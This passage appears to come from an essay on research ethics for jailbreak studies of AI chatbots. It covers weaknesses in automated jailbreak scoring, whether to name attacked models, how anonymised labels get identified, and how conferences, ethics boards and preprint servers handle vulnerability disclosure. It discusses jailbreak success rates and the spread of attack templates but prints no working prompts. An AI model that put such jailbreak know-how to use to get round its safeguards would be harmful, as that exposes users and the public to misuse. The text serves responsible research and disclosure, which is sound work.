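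The automated scoring has a similar weakness, because it misses many successful jailbreak attempts. A human check of 600 responses found that it had wrongly flagged only 2.3 per cent of the failures but had missed 23.6 per cent of the successes. It missed about a third of the successes for biology, compared with 11.4 per cent for cyberattacks. If it missed a third for every jailbreak, even one that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67 per cent and not count as universal. Ten jailbreaks did count as universal on Grok 4.3, so the error varies from one jailbreak to another. Even so, finding no universal jailbreaks for biology is weaker evidence than finding none for cyberattacks.

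The test conditions also differed. The researchers tested Gemini in the week of 29 June and the other three in the week of 13 July, and they capped Gemini's responses at a much shorter length. The cap probably made little difference, since they found possible truncation in fewer than 0.1 per cent of cases. They didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate, and they calculated the dollar costs for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software.

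Readers of the leaderboard also need to know which of the four companies have FAR.AI test their models before release, because a ranking that names companies can help one sell its product against another's.

### Naming without ranking

Schwarz named the models in *Unvalidated Trust* so that other people could repeat his tests, compare later versions with his results and fix the problems. He writes that he isn't accusing any company of negligence or ranking the products, and that his findings apply only to default settings between 20 August and 10 September 2025.

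Readers will compare the columns of a table whatever the author tells them, so Schwarz's error margins are more useful than his disclaimer. He generally ran each experiment 50 or 100 times per model and gave a margin for every rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a jailbreak works on one model in 20 of 50 attempts and on another in 28 of 50. If the two models were equally vulnerable, chance would still produce a gap of at least 16 percentage points about one time in nine. Printing the margins (roughly 28 to 54 per cent and 42 to 69 per cent) shows readers why they shouldn't choose a product on this evidence.

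Schwarz lists a key linking models to their providers among his restricted materials, although all four model names appear in the public paper.

Researchers can rank models by name if their test is large, and can still name a model after a small test if they report its result with a wide margin of error. MLCommons takes a position between these two, publishing grades for named models but pooling the details.

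### From twelve candidates to one

Authors who replace a model's name with a label often reveal its identity by accident. In this invented example, a paper describes a jailbreak of "Model A, a leading commercial chatbot", and twelve products fit that description. The paper doesn't include the jailbreak, so readers can't identify the product by trying the jailbreak on each one, but the rest of the paper contains four clues to which product it is.

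| Clue in the paper | How a reader uses it | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| "We ran all tests in the first week of March" | Three candidates came out later, and one had already closed | 8 |
| The model accepts audio files and displays a summary of its reasoning | The companies' product pages list these features | 4 |
| Two million tokens of output cost $30 | Companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and two of the four charge $15 per million | 2 |
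| A refusal quoted in full | The reader asks both products something they refuse, and only one uses that wording | 1 |

The whole search takes an afternoon and needs no technical skill. An attacker or a rival company might well do it, but a school choosing a chatbot won't, so in this case the label hides the name mainly from people who would have used it to protect themselves.

The authors could have made the model harder to identify by giving the date as "early 2026", leaving out the price and paraphrasing the refusal. But removing such details weakens a paper as evidence, because readers need the exact date to judge whether the result still holds, and the model's features may explain why the jailbreak worked.

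The researchers could also have asked a colleague who knew nothing about the project to spend an hour trying to identify the product. When a colleague can identify it, researchers should remove more clues or print the name.

### When a label protects anyone

Replacing a model's name with a label protects users only if there are many plausible candidates, the paper contains few clues, and testing all the candidates would take an attacker a lot of effort. A paper about jailbreaking a customer-service bot from one of 200 small companies might meet these conditions. Most papers about leading chatbots don't, because there are few candidates and anybody can open an account to test them.

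Even a good label is most useful while the developer is working on a fix, when hiding the name for another month may prevent some misuse. Once the fix is in place, the name is of very little use to attackers, but customers and other researchers still need it. Authors who use a label for this reason should print the date when they will release the key, and give the key to someone who will release it if they don't.

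If the developer refuses to fix the problem, the case for anonymising the model gets weaker over time, because more attackers find the flaw on their own while customers keep using the product without a warning. Researchers can then name the product, even if they still withhold the jailbreak.

A label may also protect the authors from a lawsuit or a closed account. That can be a good reason to use one, but they should say so in the paper instead of presenting the label as a safety measure.

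Authors have reason to tell the developer about the problem whether or not they name the model in the paper. Every company that reads about "Model A" may assume it belongs to a competitor. Even a developer that recognises its own product can't reproduce the problem without the prompts and settings, which the authors can send privately. Authors who are worried enough about misuse to hide a product's name therefore have an especially strong reason to contact the company that can fix the problem.

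## Who can hold authors to a disclosure norm?

Researchers who want to print a working jailbreak template, or to publish without telling the developer, seldom need anyone's permission. Several institutions could object, but most of those with a say over what the paper prints see the study late, and any that see it early have little influence.

| Gatekeeper | When it sees the work | What it can do | What it tends to miss |
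|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | Before the experiments | Attach conditions to the money | The jailbreak, which nobody has found yet |
| University ethics board | Before the experiments | Refuse or change a study of people | Harm caused by publication |
| Employer | At any stage | Block publication | Risks that it would rather not know about |
| Conference reviewers and ethics committee | After the experiments | Ask for changes or reject the paper | Problems that no reviewer flags |
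| Preprint server | On the day of release | Refuse the paper | Whether the authors told anybody |
| Code or dataset host | After the upload | Remove files or restrict access | Copies that people have already downloaded |

### What an ethics board looks at

In the United States, a university's institutional review board must approve government-funded research on human subjects. Sri Ramulu, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ethics in Computer Security Research* that research without human subjects doesn't need this approval, even if it could hurt people. Researchers in some countries have no such board.

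An ethics board may find nothing to review in a jailbreak study unless the researchers pay people to rate the responses, as the StrongREJECT team did. The board would then ask whether the raters consented and whether the material might distress them. It could approve the study without asking which prompts the authors plan to print, and the paper could truthfully report an ethics approval that did not cover disclosure.

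Another problem, as Partnership on AI points out, is that boards generally act before the research starts, when there is no jailbreak to discuss. They also depend on what applicants tell them. One of the 24 security researchers whom Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed had seen authors give a board as little information as possible to get an easy approval.

Security conferences no longer treat approval from an ethics review board as enough. USENIX, which runs the USENIX Security conference, says in its 2026 guidelines that it doesn't expect these boards to understand security research well. ACM CCS, another leading security conference, says in its 2026 template that approval is "neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient".

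### How a dispute over Linux changed peer review

The conferences learned this from a case unrelated to AI. Researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately flawed changes to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used open-source operating system, to see whether such changes could get in. They hadn't asked the developers for consent. During peer review they followed advice to consult their ethics board, which decided that the study had no human subjects. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper for 2021, and the researchers withdrew it after a public outcry.

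The researchers tested the Linux developers without their knowledge, and a review board can fail to recognise that as research on people. A board is even less likely to object to a jailbreak study, where the people at risk are strangers whom somebody might harm after reading the paper.

In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, a study for the 2026 CCS conference, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues traced what happened next through 99 calls for papers, 37 review forms and 20 interviews. The IEEE symposium and USENIX Security set up research ethics committees in 2022. Nine interviewees mentioned the Linux paper as a reason. One senior researcher thought it was only a catalyst, because concern about ethics was growing anyway. The conferences had also grown too large for a programme committee to meet in one room and discuss every submission, as it once had.

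A paper reaches the ethics committee only if a reviewer flags it. One or two members then read it, ask the authors questions through the submission system and make a recommendation. The committee can't reject a paper, because the programme chairs make that decision. NDSS, another of the four leading security conferences, also has an ethics committee, while CCS leaves the job to the chairs of its subject tracks.

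Flagging is the weak point for jailbreak papers, because a reviewer who is busy checking whether an attack works may never ask whether the developer knows about it. One interviewee suggested that committees also check a random sample of papers, which would catch some of these cases and take a modest amount of reviewers' time.

### What the written rules require

USENIX Security has unusually detailed rules, and it loosened them in 2026. The table compares the rules for the August 2026 conference with the preliminary call for August 2027, which USENIX revised in July 2026.

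| Subject | 2026 conference | 2027 conference |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the developer | Before submission, unless the authors argue convincingly for waiting | No rule of its own, but it points authors to the 2026 guidelines |
| Reporting this in the paper | Authors must state whom they told and what happened | No rule of its own |
| Ethics appendix | Required | Strongly encouraged |
| Artefacts | Public, or the authors explain why not | Public, or the authors explain why not |
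| Printing harmful examples | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Naming products | No specific rule | No specific rule |

USENIX's 2026 rule on notice is stricter than what many jailbreak authors do. USENIX expects researchers to report a vulnerability as soon as they discover it, and anyone who waits has to show that waiting is better for users or the public. *ADVERSA* and *REPRO*, the two papers whose authors told no developer because the attacks were "already known", would struggle to meet that test, since a report that might achieve little doesn't necessarily leave users worse off.

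The rule covers "vulnerabilities", and some developers deny that a jailbreak is one, so an author could argue that the rule doesn't apply. USENIX reviewers would probably apply it anyway, because the conference lists jailbreaks among the attacks within its scope.

Other parts of the 2026 guidelines apply to jailbreak research. Authors who test a live service must consider how the tests burden the provider and its other users. If they break its terms of service, they must weigh the risks first, though they may leave the details out of the paper. Citing an earlier study that did the same thing isn't enough.

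For 2027, USENIX expects established research methods to need only limited ethical analysis and wants to reserve detailed analysis for work with new or substantial risks. This is sensible for most papers but harder to apply to jailbreak papers, where a routine method may produce a dangerous template. The chairs can still reject a paper on ethical grounds, and reviewers can ask for information that the authors left out.

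CCS 2026 requires an ethics section and refers authors to USENIX's 2026 policy for detailed guidance, so the two conferences have much the same expectations.

Conferences on machine learning and language technology rely more on checklists and general codes of ethics. NeurIPS, one of the largest, began asking authors in 2020 to discuss the good and bad social effects of their work, and now uses a checklist. ICLR has its own code. According to Lent and colleagues, authors at the major language-technology venues must follow the Association for Computing Machinery's code, which can't give exact guidance for every difficult case.

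Authors can satisfy a general code by thinking about misuse, without contacting anyone. Lent and colleagues read 80 language-technology papers and found none that recorded a report to a developer. Sri Ramulu and colleagues found that 257 of 1,154 papers at the four leading security conferences in 2024 mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities. Part of the gap comes from the subject matter, since many security papers concern flaws in particular products, but the security conferences had also spent years telling authors to expect questions about disclosure.

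USENIX Security has no specific rule on naming products, so authors decide for themselves, and a reviewer who disagrees has no such rule to cite. Sri Ramulu and colleagues found one paper from 2024 that withheld the brands of vulnerable devices, citing ethical concerns.

### When the ethics statement becomes a formula

USENIX Security made ethics sections compulsory for its 2025 conference. Hantke and colleagues report that the conference rejected over 20 per cent of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because the section was missing. One programme chair said of the requirement that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it". A conference can therefore enforce the presence of a statement very effectively if it is willing to impose an unpopular requirement.

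Enforcing the content is harder. Two junior researchers admitted copying wording from other papers or having a language model write the section. A senior researcher compared the requirement to strict password rules, which led people to reuse weak passwords. But more than half of the 20 interviewees said writing the section helped them think about their own research. These interviews can't show how common either experience is, and people who agree to talk about ethics for an hour probably care about it more than most.

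The best argument for a compulsory ethics section is that the worst problems come from authors who don't realise that ethics applies to their work. These authors are also the most likely to skip an optional section. Hantke and colleagues recommend keeping the section compulsory, with clearly defined exceptions, but USENIX has since made it optional.

The change also shows how quickly guidance goes out of date. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (August 2025) was meant to help authors identify everyone their research might affect, as the 2026 rules demanded. Less than a year later, the appendix it was written to help with had become optional. Half of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees complained that conferences change their guidelines every year. One interviewee had seen a leading conference accept a paper that another conference had rejected on ethical grounds.

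Disclosure statements are harder to fake when authors are asked for facts. Anyone can copy "we followed responsible disclosure practices" from another paper, but a developer can contradict "We wrote to the developer on 3 March and it replied on 9 March". In its 2026 rule, USENIX asks authors whom they told and what came of it, which is harder to answer with boilerplate than a general request to discuss harms and benefits.

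### The reviewer who works for the developer

The earlier dilemma, in which a reviewer learns of a flaw in their employer's product, comes from Kohno and colleagues' *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023), which examines such cases under two kinds of moral theory. Consequentialists judge an action by its results, so they could favour telling the employer if that would protect many users. Deontologists judge it by duties and rights, so they could favour silence, because the authors submitted their work on the understanding that reviewers would keep it confidential.

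USENIX requires reviewers to keep every submission confidential and read it only to evaluate it, so a reviewer who passed a jailbreak to an employer would break the rules. But USENIX's list of conflicts of interest doesn't include working for the company whose model the authors attacked. An AI company's employee could therefore easily receive a paper about that company's chatbot, particularly since such employees are often the most knowledgeable reviewers available.

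Jailbreaks make the dilemma worse. A template may work on five companies' models, so a reviewer who tips off their employer protects only that company's users. The employer could also block the template within days. Another reviewer who then tried and failed to reproduce the result might conclude that the authors had exaggerated.

Even a careful reviewer may accidentally pass the template to the developer. Running it on a hosted chatbot is a reasonable way to check the paper, but it also sends the template to the developer's servers, where monitoring may detect it. The authors' own experiments also sent it there. The developer may therefore already have the jailbreak in its logs, but this is a poor substitute for a report because the developer may not have noticed it.

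The reviewer can avoid most of this by asking the chairs whether the authors have told the developer. The chairs can then ask the authors without naming the reviewer.

If the authors refuse to report a jailbreak to the developer, the chairs can reject the paper, but this may leave users worse off. The reviewers know about an unfixed jailbreak but have promised not to mention it, and the authors can still publish elsewhere. A conference could prevent this by making authors agree, when they submit, that the chairs may notify the developer if the authors won't. The USENIX rules contain no such condition. Adding one would probably deter some authors from submitting, but mostly those who did not plan to report the jailbreak.

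### Open artefacts against restraint

Conferences also want other researchers to be able to check results, which can conflict with withholding jailbreak examples. USENIX Security introduced an open-science policy in 2025. Under USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy*, the conference will reject a paper whose authors don't share their artefacts, even after conditional acceptance. Authors who want to withhold a jailbreak template therefore need an exemption.

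The 2026 rules allow an exception for attack methods that people could misuse "before defenses are deployed". That wording suits ordinary software, where authors can release the attack once a patch is out. It suits open-weight models badly, because nobody can patch the copies people have already downloaded. The 2027 rules refer only to "adversarial risk", without suggesting that the risk will end.

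The 2026 rules also made acceptance depend on the continued public availability of any artefact that authors supplied at submission. Taken literally, this meant that authors who let reviewers examine a dangerous template were committing to publish it. As a side effect, careful authors had a good reason to withhold such material from reviewers.

The 2027 rules fix this. Authors should submit their artefacts wherever possible and say which ones they won't make public. Only the committee members assigned to the paper may see them. This makes confidential review, discussed earlier as a way to verify results, part of the normal process at one leading conference.

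Sharing a working jailbreak template with reviewers still carries some risk. To protect reviewers' anonymity, authors must supply artefacts through anonymous links that don't track who opens them. If a link leaked, the authors might never know. They could reduce the risk by encrypting the file and giving the password only in the submitted paper, so that the link alone would be useless.

### What became of the Partnership on AI recommendations

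Partnership on AI anticipated that conferences and funders might require researchers to publish work they consider risky. In one of its hypothetical cases, a team decides that publishing its training data would be irresponsible, and a conference that requires all data to be public rejects its paper. In another, a team discovers serious risks halfway through a project whose funding depends on publishing everything.

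In its white paper, the organisation made six recommendations to individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. It addressed all three because it thought none could succeed alone. A laboratory that delays a release to work on safeguards may lose out to a competitor that doesn't, and a talented young researcher may avoid an employer that reviews risky papers before publication.

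The project also suggested that authors discuss the risks of their work in the paper, or privately with reviewers if public discussion might give attackers ideas. It proposed a pool of security experts, social scientists and others who could advise on difficult publication decisions under confidentiality agreements. It also suggested that employers review papers internally, with a quick route for low-risk work.

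Conferences have since adopted parts of this programme, though not necessarily because of Partnership on AI. USENIX's 2026 guidelines refer authors to *The Menlo Report* and to Kohno and colleagues instead. USENIX Security required a discussion of risks for two years before making it optional. Its exemptions for dangerous artefacts cover the case of the rejected team.

Hantke and colleagues heard of a service that answered authors' ethics questions but closed because few people used it. One explanation was that authors whose work needs an ethics committee may not have thought about ethics beforehand. Several junior researchers still wanted to consult a committee before starting a study, but at least four senior researchers thought there were too few people to provide this. Many of the researchers Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed supported a permanent advisory body for the whole field,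 but nobody knew who would staff or fund it.

### Publishing without a gatekeeper

The peer review period could give developers plenty of time to respond. The first deadline for USENIX Security 2027 was 25 August 2026, and final versions of accepted papers are due on 14 January 2027. Authors who wrote to the developer on the first date and published nothing until the second would give the developer 142 days, well over the recommended 60 to 90. They can also ask USENIX to hold the paper back until the conference opens on 11 August 2027.

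USENIX lets authors post a preprint at any time during review. If they notify the developer when they submit and post the preprint the next day, the developer gets one day's notice before the jailbreak is public. A reviewer might then object in November to a printed template that anyone has been able to copy since August.

Rejection doesn't help much either, because authors can publish elsewhere and an attacker can use a jailbreak template wherever it appears. Two of the researchers interviewed by Hantke and colleagues played down the worry about publication elsewhere because papers in lesser venues have little effect on the field or on an academic career, which may be true but doesn't address misuse. Conferences have sometimes accepted a controversial paper and attached a statement of concern to its first page, but preprints circulate without the statement.

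A preprint server could ask authors whether they had told the developer. Even a yes-or-no question would reach people who never submit to a security conference. The server would have to take their word for it, since checking would mean contacting companies about thousands of papers. arXiv, the largest preprint server in computing, screens submissions but doesn't peer-review them. Authors who regret printing a template can withdraw the paper there, but the earlier version stays available.

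Sites that host code and datasets have more control after publication, because they can delete a repository or require readers to request access. A separate file is easier to restrict than a paragraph in a paper, so authors have a practical reason to keep prompts out of the text even when they intend to release them.

Funders could require a plan for reporting flaws as a condition of a grant, and could ensure that any promise of open publication exempts dangerous material. Employers have the most power, because they can read a paper before anyone else and stop it, but they also have the most obvious conflict of interest when the paper concerns their own product. Partnership on AI warns that a company may present a restrictive policy as responsible publication when its real purpose is to protect intellectual property. An AI company could use the same excuse to hide a jailbreak that embarrasses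 it.
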